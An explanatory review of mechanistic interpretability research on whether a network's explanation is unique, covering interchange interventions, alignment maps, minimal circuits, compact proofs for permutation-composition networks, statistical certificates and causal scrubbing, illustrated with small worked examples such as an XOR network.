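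Solutions also vary less on some tasks. An earlier study had found that networks share one solution on a fourth task, in which a cue indicates which inputs the network should add up over time. When Turner and colleagues tested such networks on unfamiliar inputs, the networks' responses varied considerably, but only in degree.

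## How many explanations fit a single network?

Different networks trained on the same task may need different explanations. Less obviously, a single network could also have several. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks and counted how many explanations of each one pass the tests interpretability researchers normally use.

Méloux and colleagues borrow the term identifiability from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if the data, together with the model's assumptions, allow only one value for each parameter. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, for instance, we cannot identify either of them. Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. They observe that researchers rarely state that they assume explanations are identifiable, but often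 write about "the circuit" for a task, as though there could be only one.

### Two accounts of one XOR network

*Paper Spotlight*, a 2025 blog post about their study, gives an example we can check by hand. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs A and B is 1. It has three hidden units, whose activations are almost exactly 0 or 1. Unit h1 copies A, h2 copies B, and h3 is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output is 1 when h1 + h2 − 2h3 is greater than 1/2.

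In the post, two students explain this network. One says the hidden layer computes "A but not B" (h1 − h3) and "B but not A" (h2 − h3), and that the output unit is an OR gate, which is 1 if either value is 1. The other says the hidden layer computes "A or B" (h1 + h2 − h3) and "not both" (1 − h3), and that the output unit is an AND gate, which is 1 only if both values are 1.

| A, B | h1, h2, h3 | A but not B | B but not A | A or B | Not both | Output |
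|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights fit both accounts. The total h1 + h2 − 2h3 equals "A but not B" plus "B but not A", so it exceeds 1/2 when at least one of these terms is 1. It also equals "A or B" plus "not both" minus 1, so it exceeds 1/2 only when both of those terms are 1.

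Interchange interventions do not decide between the two accounts either. Suppose the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1). To test the OR account, we overwrite "A but not B" with its source value, which is also 0, so the output stays at 0 as predicted. To test the AND account, we overwrite "A or B" with its source value, 1, and leave "not both" at 1. The total rises to 1 and the output becomes 1, again as predicted. Both accounts pass for all 16 pairs of base and source. Swapping an activation separated the two adders at the start because the rival hypotheses were about the same unit. Here each test overwrites a different combination of the three activations, so neither test can refute the other account.

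### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained their XOR network instead of setting its weights by hand. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, so it is small enough for a computer to go through all its circuits. They tested the two strategies researchers use to explain a network.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that computed XOR without error. They then looked for a logic gate that each unit in the circuit could represent. A unit can represent a gate if there is a cutoff that turns its activations into the gate's outputs, with those above it read as 1 and those below it as 0. The gate's inputs are the values in the previous layer. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in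 total.

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then locate it in the network. In this case, the researcher proposes a logical formula for XOR and looks for units that hold its intermediate values. A placement of those values in units is perfect if its interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect placements, including some for each formula.

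### How different are the explanations?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition excludes harmless differences, such as those between explanations at two of Marr's levels. They consider most of the 45,702 explanations incompatible.

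However, two explanations can be incompatible in this sense even if they differ only slightly. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In 12 of them, a certain unit in the first layer represents "not both", with a cutoff of −0.003, while in the other 12 it represents "neither", with a cutoff of 0.321. The unit's activation must therefore be lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when one is, and highest when neither is. Because a logic gate has only two values, an interpreter has to merge the middle level with one of the others. If the rules allowed three values, "the number of inputs that are 1" would cover both interpretations. Kolen similarly objected to extracting automata from hidden states because the result depended on how the observer divided those states.

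The formulas that fit this second network are also closely related. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four fitted. One is "not both, and at least one", and another is "not (both or neither)". These two have the same intermediate values, except that 0 and 1 are swapped. The other two add an unnecessary check of whether either input is 1. All four therefore rely on the same two facts about the inputs, and a reader could reasonably call them one algorithm.

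The two strategies also accept very different numbers of explanations. The second network has 114,230 circuit interpretations but only 12 placements of formulas. One likely reason is that a circuit interpretation has to fit only the network's normal runs, while a placement also has to predict the results of interventions. The very large counts therefore reflect the weakness of the first test more than the number of algorithms in the network. Even the stricter test leaves more than one explanation, and the OR and AND accounts show that the remaining explanations can disagree about what a unit does.

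### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the count on networks of different widths, each trained on one logic gate such as AND or XOR. The medians below leave out networks for which they found no explanation:

| Units in each hidden layer | Median number of circuit interpretations | Median number of placements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that leave out at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

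A network with more to do has less spare capacity, so it may have fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per hidden layer to compute up to six gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, but did not change significantly after that. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of formulas that fitted, but did not significantly change the number of placements per formula. They also found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate.

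They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It takes 784 pixels as input and has two layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and an output. Listing all its circuits is impossible, so they searched only the last part, from the first three-unit layer to the output, using the activations it receives from real images. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduce this part's output. Any circuit that works in the earlier part can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit of this kind or at least 3,209.

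This is weaker evidence about large networks than it seems. The part they searched is as small as the XOR network, and they made it narrow on purpose. They also counted only circuits, many of which may differ by a single connection. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might disappear in larger models, but argue that anyone who believes this has to show why. (A later section covers the evidence from language models.)

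### When the alignment map does the computing

The OR and AND accounts each depend on an alignment map, the rule for which activations stand for which variable. Both maps use simple sums and differences of activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

According to a third account of the hand-made XOR network, the hidden layer passes on A in a variable, and the output unit computes XOR from this variable and B. This is wrong because the output unit only compares a weighted sum with 1/2, and comparing a weighted sum of A and B with a threshold can't compute XOR. An ordinary swap reveals the mistake. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, overwriting h1 changes the hidden activations from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0). The network then outputs 1, but the account predicts 0, since XOR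 of 1 and 1 is 0.

Now suppose the map replaces h3 with a new number, h3 − h1 × h2, which is 0 for all four inputs. To intervene, we convert the activations, overwrite h1, and convert back. In the same example, the converted activations (0, 1, 0) become (1, 1, 0). Converting back adds h1 × h2, which is now 1, to the third number, so the network receives (1, 1, 1) and outputs 0, as predicted. With this map, the false account passes for all 16 pairs, but only because the map recomputes whether both inputs are 1 when converting back. According to the account, the output unit does that work.

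Sutter and colleagues prove that a map of this sort exists for any algorithm that solves the task, on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs apart, so its activations always reveal which input the network received.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
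4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption fails for the adder that holds a and b+c, which gives the same activations for (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2). But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy this assumption, if we ignore rounding.

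The proof turns the map into a lookup table. Since the input can be determined from a layer's activations, the map can look up the value of any of the algorithm's variables for that input. It can also store enough information in each of its new numbers to identify the layer's whole state. This covers normal runs.

A swap combines numbers from different inputs, usually in a way that no normal run produces. The only restriction the definition of an alignment map places on these combinations is that no two may map to the same activations. The map can therefore look up the algorithm's answer for each combination and assign it activations that make the rest of the network output that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. A small enough change to them leaves the output the same, so a continuous range of activations gives each answer. The combinations can be listed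 one by one, so this range always has enough activations to give each combination its own.

With such a map, the network passes every interchange intervention. This is no evidence about the network, because we could have built a map for a rival algorithm just as easily. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

Proving that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps, using networks whose calculations can be run backwards. They tested these maps on Pythia, a family of language models, with a version of the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The correct answer is the name of the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm chooses the name using a single variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or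 ABBA.

The trained maps reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million weights. The theorem does not cover these models, because untrained models do not solve the task. Evidently the map can learn to do the task itself, as long as the model's activations still contain the names and can be pushed towards the right output.

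When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low. The perfect scores came from tests that used familiar names in new sentences, so testing with new names is a simple safeguard that would have shown they were misleading. On another task, which involves comparing pairs of inputs, the maps scored no better than about 50% for one of three algorithms, although the necessary information seemed to be present. Sutter and colleagues think these maps were too small. In practice, even a powerful map does not make every algorithm fit, but a perfect score can still be very weak evidence for an algorithm.

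### Would simpler maps help?

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, in which each new number is a weighted sum of activations. This restriction rules out the false account of the XOR network. According to that account, changing A from 0 to 1 should switch the output on when B is 0 and off when B is 1. A linear swap changes the output unit's total by the same amount whatever B is, so it cannot do both.

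The OR and AND accounts still hold, because their variables are already weighted sums (the constant in "not both" does not affect a swap). They hold even if we allow only rotations, the kind of linear map that distributed alignment search uses. The AND account can use the direction (1, 1, −1) for "A or B" and (1, 1, 2) for "not both", and the OR account can use (0.79, −0.21, −0.58) and (−0.21, 0.79, −0.58). Méloux and colleagues were stricter still, matching variables to particular units rather than to mixtures of them, and they found 159 placements. Allowing only simple maps therefore reduces the number of explanations but does not guarantee a single one.

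There is some evidence that linear maps detect something real. As the largest Pythia model in the study learned the name task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's own, while the most powerful maps were close to perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say it doesn't give them a formal reason to prefer linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

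A linear map might also miss a variable that a network stores in a non-linear way. Sutter and colleagues cite studies of recurrent networks that store sequences like this. The dilemma in their title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may overlook part of the algorithm, but those who allow any map can find an algorithm that is not there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Researchers did not settle a similar argument about decoders, which can also learn to compute a value instead of finding it.

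### Would the smallest circuit be unique?

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits, so we could keep only the smallest circuit that works. A common search method is greedy pruning, which tests one part at a time and permanently removes it if the output stays right without it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how this method can stop before it reaches the smallest circuit.

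Their example is a network that returns its input x, a number between 0 and 1, by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x. Three hidden units hold the three terms, and the output unit combines them. Removing a hidden unit means setting it to zero:

| Hidden units removed | What is left | Output for x = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x | 0.6 |
| The first | −ReLU(x) + x | 0 |
| The second | ReLU(x) + x | 1.2 |
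| The third | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | 0 |
| The first and second | x | 0.6 |
| The second and third | ReLU(x) | 0.6 |

Greedy pruning tests removing each unit separately. Every removal changes the output, so pruning stops with the whole network, even though removing two of the three hidden units together would leave the output unchanged. The last two rows show a further problem. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, so either the first or the third unit is enough by itself. These two circuits tie for smallest, so size gives no reason to prefer one. Negative inputs would distinguish them, but the task has none.

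Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a network that XORs the values of six units. One unit holds B, two hold A, two hold A XOR B, and the last is always 0. The repeated values cancel, so the output is B.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | All units except the last |
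| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | B, A, A |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | A, A XOR B |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works anywhere in the network | B |

Even subset-minimal circuits are not unique here. The network contains two copies of A and two of A XOR B, so four different pairs qualify. Only the strongest requirement narrows the choice to one circuit, and finding the smallest circuit is computationally hard in general.

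Hadad and colleagues also prove that greedy pruning always ends with a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit can never break it. The ReLU network violates this condition, because the third unit works alone but fails when the first is added. One way to satisfy the condition is a stricter test that requires the circuit to work for a whole range of inputs, whatever values the parts outside it take, including values from different inputs. If we could set the first ReLU unit to 1 and the second to 0, the output would be x + 1, so the third unit alone would no longer be enough. By this test, no circuit smaller than the whole network works. The size of the smallest circuit therefore depends on the test as well as the network.

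Stricter tests rule out many candidate explanations. Hadad and colleagues used greedy pruning to find circuits in networks that classify images. Of the circuits that passed on sampled images, only between 9.5% and 46.5% also worked for all small changes to those images. But they do not report how many different circuits would pass the stricter test. Méloux and colleagues doubt that size alone can decide between explanations. They ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more unit, and in their experiments sparsity did not single out one explanation.

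### Is it enough to predict and control?

Perhaps we don't need a unique explanation. On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues trace to philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen, an explanation is good if it serves its purpose, such as predicting what the network will do or showing how to change it. A network can therefore have several good explanations.

In a dispute about distributed alignment search, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned in 2023 of an "interpretability illusion" in interventions on subspaces, which are combinations of activations. Such an intervention can change the output by activating a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the network's normal computation. A researcher could then conclude that the subspace carries a variable when the network uses another pathway.

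This problem occurs in the following network, which should return its input x, either 0 or 1. The network has three activations, and its output is m + 2d. The first activation, m, equals x. The second, u, also equals x but does not affect the output. The third, d, is 0 for both inputs. Swapping u alone or d alone therefore changes nothing, but swapping the part of (u, d) along the diagonal direction (1, 1) changes the output. With 0 as the base and 1 as the source, (u, d) changes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the output becomes 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. With the inputs exchanged, (u, d) changes from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the output becomes 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0. The diagonal passes every interchange intervention, although the network normally relies only on m.

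Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued that an explanation found in this way still lets researchers predict and manipulate the network's behaviour. Sutter and colleagues summarise two further arguments from the reply, that the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the method and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on how a cause is defined. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once both sides say what they want to use an explanation for.

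That is true of some purposes. Anyone who only wants to switch the output of the example network can use the diagonal. But an explanation can predict every swap of the kind used to find it and still fail on a different kind of experiment. If the diagonal really carried x to the output, deleting m would do no harm, yet without m the output is always 0. Researchers who defend an explanation as useful therefore need to say which predictions it has to get right, and test it on some that weren't used to find it.

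### Underdetermination

Philosophers of science call a choice between theories underdetermined when the evidence does not settle it. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. The two posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions for every experiment. Méloux and colleagues suggest that if physicists can accept such underdetermination, interpretability researchers may have to accept it too.

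The comparison fits the OR and AND accounts of the XOR network. We know every weight, and both accounts give the right output for every input and every swap of their own variables. Both describe the same three activations, and no hidden fact could show that either is false. *Paper Spotlight* concludes that the choice depends on which building blocks people find more useful, and suggests that people prefer those they already know from other explanations.

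It does not suit the diagonal, because an experiment can refute that explanation. Méloux and colleagues propose a stricter standard based on causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple model correctly summarises a more detailed one. An explanation would have to account for all of the network's states and show that whatever it leaves out has no effect. The diagonal fails this standard because it leaves out m. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows why even causal abstraction, in the form most researchers use, needs a limit on the alignment map. With linear maps, the OR and AND accounts would both still pass, since each leaves out only a combination of activations that does not affect the output.

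## How can two explanations of the same network be compared?

Two research groups have proposed different algorithms to explain the same kind of trained network. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine permutations and concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and concluded that the networks sort permutations into classes called cosets. Both groups supported their explanations with ablations. Both algorithms give the right answer for every input, so researchers need another way to compare the explanations.

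### Combining permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to rearrange five cards in five slots. Carrying out two permutations in a row has the same effect as a single permutation, and every permutation can be undone by a permutation. Mathematicians call a set with such a rule for combining its members a group. The numbers from 0 to 112 with addition modulo 113 are also a group, but the order in which we add them doesn't matter, whereas the order in which we permute cards can. If we swap the cards in slots 1 and 2, and then those in slots 2 and 3, the card from slot 1 ends up in slot 3. If we make the swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in slot 2.

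The network receives two permutations, a first move and a second move, and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying the first and then the second. This gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Each permutation is a separate symbol, so the input doesn't show which card goes where. Each hidden ReLU unit adds a number that depends on the first move to a number that depends on the second. The output layer turns the activations into a score for each of the 120 possible answers.

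### Matrices or cosets?

We can write a permutation of five cards as a 5×5 grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row 3 and column 1 if the card in slot 1 moves to slot 3. Multiplying two grids as matrices gives the grid of the combined permutation. The grids are partly redundant, so 4×4 matrices are enough. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up a matrix for each of the two input permutations, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. An answer's score is then the number of cards it puts in the right slot, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm becomes the Clock.

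Chughtai and colleagues found several signs of this in a trained network. The card count and the sign of the permutation together explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. The sign is 1 if an even number of swaps produces the permutation and −1 if an odd number does. The network's lookup tables used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, the number needed for 16 matrix entries and one sign. The researchers also reported finding the entries of the multiplied matrix in the activations of the hidden units.

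Stander and colleagues instead describe units that each check for one thing, for example whether the card from slot 1 ends up in slot 5. The 120 permutations fall into five classes of 24 according to where they send the card in slot 1. They also fall into five other classes according to which slot's card they send to slot 5. These classes are cosets. In the example, the number that the unit takes from each move depends only on the move's class:

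| Slot s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if the first move sends the card in slot 1 to s | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number if the second move sends the card in s to slot 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first move sends the card to slot 2 and the second sends the card in slot 2 to slot 5, the numbers −2 and 2 cancel, and the unit stays at zero. If the first move sends the card to slot 4 instead, the total is 2 + 2 = 4, so the unit is active and the network lowers the scores of all answers in which the card ends up in slot 5. If the first move leaves the card in slot 1, the total is −4 + 2 = −2. The ReLU turns this into zero, although the card does not reach slot 5. A second unit with all its signs reversed covers such cases. Checks for all 25 pairs of starting and final slots together identify any permutation.

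Stander and colleagues removed every unit whose numbers showed no tendency to follow cosets, and accuracy did not change in 126 of 128 networks. They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value. If the coset account is right, this should help, because one unit then covers both directions. The average error fell from about 2×10⁻⁶ to 4×10⁻¹³, an improvement that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

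Apart from the signs, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. They could also explain why the scores had looked like evidence that they do. A network that counts how many cosets an answer shares with the right one produces scores that correlate with those of the matrix account.

### Scoring an explanation by a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a way to score explanations. They write a program, called a verifier, that examines a network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy, a number that may be too low but never too high. Always returning zero would be valid but useless, while running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. A good explanation should let the verifier skip most of that work and still return a high bound, which makes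 the result a compact proof.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. A number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. On the input (5, 20, 30, 31), for example, 31 receives about 77% of the attention, 30 receives 23%, and 5 and 20 receive almost none.

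Gross and colleagues wrote 102 verifiers that rely on this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

| What the verifier does | Average proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 99.9% | 1.4×10¹⁴ |
| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 3.4×10⁷ |
| Uses the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2.1×10⁶ |

The second verifier works because the head computes a weighted average. If the largest number wins against each smaller number separately, it also wins against any mixture of them. The third verifier avoids even these checks by assuming the most harmful case for whatever the explanation leaves out. For instance, the explanation leaves out the small direct effect that the last number in the input has on the output. The verifier finds the most harmful effect any number could have in that position and assumes it for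 every input.

The bound therefore measures how well an explanation fits the network. For proofs of the same kind, networks whose weights matched the explanation more closely tended to get higher bounds. The tendency was moderate, and in the clearest case the match accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

The main obstacle is noise. If we add up 100 errors of +1 or −1 at random, the total is typically about 10, because most of them cancel. A verifier that knows no reason for the cancellation has to allow for a total of 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices that the network multiplies together, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became worthless. (Surprise accounting, which the next section covers, also weighs an explanation's length against what it leaves unexplained.)

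### What both accounts had missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, used compact proofs to judge the dispute about permutations. They first re-examined the networks and found a structure that neither earlier team had described.

Each of the 4×4 matrices describes a movement of a four-dimensional space that rearranges five evenly spaced points, just as a permutation rearranges the five cards. (For permutations of four objects, the space has three dimensions and the points are the corners of a tetrahedron.) The network computes each point's position along one direction, which gives five numbers that add up to zero, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the earlier example.

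A complete circuit has a unit for each of the 25 pairs of slots. All the units use the same five numbers, but their output weights depend on the pair. Apart from scale, the unit that checks for a move from slot 1 to slot 5 subtracts 0.8 times its activation from every answer that makes this move and adds 0.2 times its activation to every other.

With the five numbers in the example, the activations of the 25 units always total 40, whatever the two moves are. Every answer therefore gains 0.2 × 40 = 8 points, then loses the full activation of the five units that check for its own moves. For the right answer, these five units are all at zero:

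| Answer | Gained | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Swaps the two cards that were in slots 1 and 2 between the moves | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Swaps the two cards that were in slots 1 and 5 between the moves | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The right answer always gets the highest score, although no part of the network multiplies matrices. Under the matrix explanation, the two wrong answers should score equally, because each puts three cards in the right slot. But a trained network contains several circuits, and if their sets of five numbers differ, the differences between the wrong answers' scores tend to average out. The final scores can then resemble those of matrix multiplication, much as modular-addition networks with random shifts produced the Clock's scores without multiplying.

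Wu and colleagues prove that the numbers a unit takes from a move have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions. Each group had therefore described single units correctly. The new account also explains why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned one set of 4×4 matrices much more often than another. A circuit for the first set needs 25 units, while a circuit for the second needs 100.

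### Which account gives the better bound?

To turn the new account into a proof, the verifier builds an idealised network that follows it exactly. In this network, an answer's score depends only on how the answer differs from the right one, so checking a single input covers all 14,400. In the example, the right answer wins by at least 2 points. The verifier then calculates, for each pair of moves, how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer's score can be at most 0.7 lower and a wrong answer's at most 1 higher, the real network must also be right. The bound is the share of pairs for which this argument works.

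A false account does not make the bound too high. It produces an idealised network unlike the real one, so the possible differences between the two are large and the argument fails.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects. Running every input took 2.20 seconds per network and showed almost perfect accuracy. The new verifier took 0.75 seconds and proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. Neither earlier explanation gave a useful bound by itself. The coset verifier returned 0% for every network, because the coset account leaves so much unspecified that the worst case always outweighed the margin. The matrix account leaves out how the ReLU units would carry out the multiplication.

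A threefold speedup is modest, but the time to run every input grows with the cube of the number of permutations, while the new verifier's time grows with the square. Six cards have 720 permutations, so the speedup should be about six times larger for a network of the same width.

How the other 55 networks work is partly open. Ten matched the new account on inspection but got weaker bounds. The remaining 45 did not match it, and the average bounds imply that practically all of them got bounds of 0%. In some of these 45, the five numbers were not the same for all units. These networks also had higher errors and larger weights, so training may have settled on an inferior solution. In others, some of the 25 units were missing. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum using only some of its terms. All 100 networks fit both earlier descriptions of single units, so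 for nearly half of them, two true descriptions of the units do not explain the whole network.

A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is weak evidence against it. The observations in the coset account are correct, yet it scores zero. The score also depends on how the informal explanation is translated into a verifier, and Wu and colleagues concede that their version of the coset account may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A failed intervention can refute an explanation, but success is weaker evidence for it. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account cannot describe, the results went in the same direction as before, so the original results did little to confirm the account.

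Even a perfect bound does not always single out one explanation. The OR and AND explanations of the XOR network both describe its weights exactly, so a verifier could prove 100% accuracy from either.

Later work mostly treats the dispute as resolved. *Sequential Group Composition*, a study of longer chains of permutations and other group members, credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts and analyses how training produces such solutions. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies the same question for a simplified form of training, in which the network sees every pair and learns the directions of its weights before their sizes.

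*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) analyzes units that apply a polynomial instead of a ReLU, so its results do not carry over directly to the networks in the dispute.

### What a limited number of experiments can establish

A compact proof requires someone to understand the network well enough to write a verifier, but a statistical certificate requires only a precise claim and a series of interventions. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out how many interventions it takes to certify a claim.

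A certificate is a rule for deciding when there is enough evidence to assert a claim about a network. Its probability of being wrong must be at most α, however the network works. On average, it needs at least log(1/α)/D* interventions, where log is the natural logarithm and D* is the average information each intervention gives for telling the network apart from the most similar network for which the claim is false. If α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the certificate needs an average of at least 300 interventions.

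If D* is zero, no number of experiments can distinguish the two explanations. D* is zero for the two adders if we record only their outputs. Recording or changing an activation inside the network makes D* positive.

Suppose the claim is that a certain set of units carries a variable, meaning that interchange interventions on the set succeed more than 90% of the time. The minimum depends on the true success rate:

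| True success rate | D* | Minimum number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0167 | 180 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.0006 | 5,230 |

Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the cost. In tests on circuits, the certificates needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

Researchers more often test a circuit on a batch of inputs and report the measured result without adjustment. In six small language models, He and colleagues found that when claims were false by half a percentage point, this practice accepted them 38% of the time with 100 inputs and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their certificates accepted no such claim in 3,600 attempts.

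### Thirty networks that track parity

To check the certificates against exact answers, He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each. Each network receives six bits in sequence and, after each one, outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd. All 30 do this without error.

For each network, the researchers looked for the smallest set of units that carries the running answer. They let the network read three bits, overwrote the chosen units with the activations they had after three other bits, and then let the network read three more. The intervention succeeds if the final answer fits the substituted bits. There are only 512 bit combinations, so they could calculate every success rate exactly. With a success threshold of 90%, the smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

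The networks therefore differ inside, but they may still use the same algorithm. All of them might track a single bit, "even so far" or "odd so far", and spread it over different numbers of units. That would be a difference at Marr's level of implementation. The size also depends on the threshold. During one network's training, it fell from four to three when the best set of three units passed 90%, while the accuracy stayed the same.

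Saying that a circuit has exactly three units means that some set of three units suffices and that no smaller set does. The second claim takes much more work to establish. An experimenter can prove the first by finding one set that works, but proving the second requires ruling out all six single units and all 15 pairs. The number of sets to test grows quickly with the number of parts. In larger language models, ruling out each attention head individually took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. A paper that reports a small working circuit has usually shown only that the circuit suffices.

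### Causal scrubbing

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research published an older method of scoring explanations, *Causal Scrubbing*, in 2022. Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once, whereas an interchange intervention usually tests one variable at a time. It replaces every activation with one from another input, as long as the explanation implies that the change makes no difference.

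Suppose a network reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. One possible explanation is that unit A checks the first number, unit B checks the second, and the third is irrelevant. This explanation allows us to swap A's activations between the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both, but not B's, because the second number is greater than 3 only in the first input. It also allows us to take activations that depend only on the third number from any input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well after all these replacements as before.

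Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets match. The score is 100% if the network's error stays the same and 0% if the error rises to the level it would have with shuffled labels. An explanation of which attention heads pass information to the output and how two of them obtain it scored 88%. A version that also covered the remaining head scored 72%. For a two-layer language model that continues repeated patterns, a simple explanation scored 35% and a revised one 86%.

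The bracket results show why it is difficult to compare explanations by this score. A more detailed explanation permits more replacements, so it has more opportunities to fail. An explanation that permits no replacements would score 100% but explain nothing. The score is therefore most useful for comparing equally detailed explanations. Redwood Research also warns that the method cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, and that a false or incomplete explanation may pass.

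Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, later wrote in a comment that the main contribution had been negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models. Among toy models, according to another comment, the explanation of modular addition held up quite well, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used tests of this kind to confirm their solutions to Casper's challenges. Geiger (2025) has since described causal scrubbing and several other methods in the common language of causal abstraction.

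### Testing whether two networks share an algorithm

All these methods need an explanation or a claim to test. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without requiring anyone to state that algorithm.

One way to test whether two networks share an algorithm is to make altered copies of each, changing only parts that play no role in the task. These changes should leave the algorithm intact. Researchers then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an algorithm, the first should resemble the second about as closely as it resembles its own altered copies.

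The method repeats this comparison many times in both directions and calculates a score called congruity. Suppose it makes 200 comparisons. If a network is closer to its own copy in 100 of them, the two networks are indistinguishable and the score is 1. The score falls to 0.8 if a network is closer to its own copy in 120 comparisons, and to 0 if it is closer in all 200.

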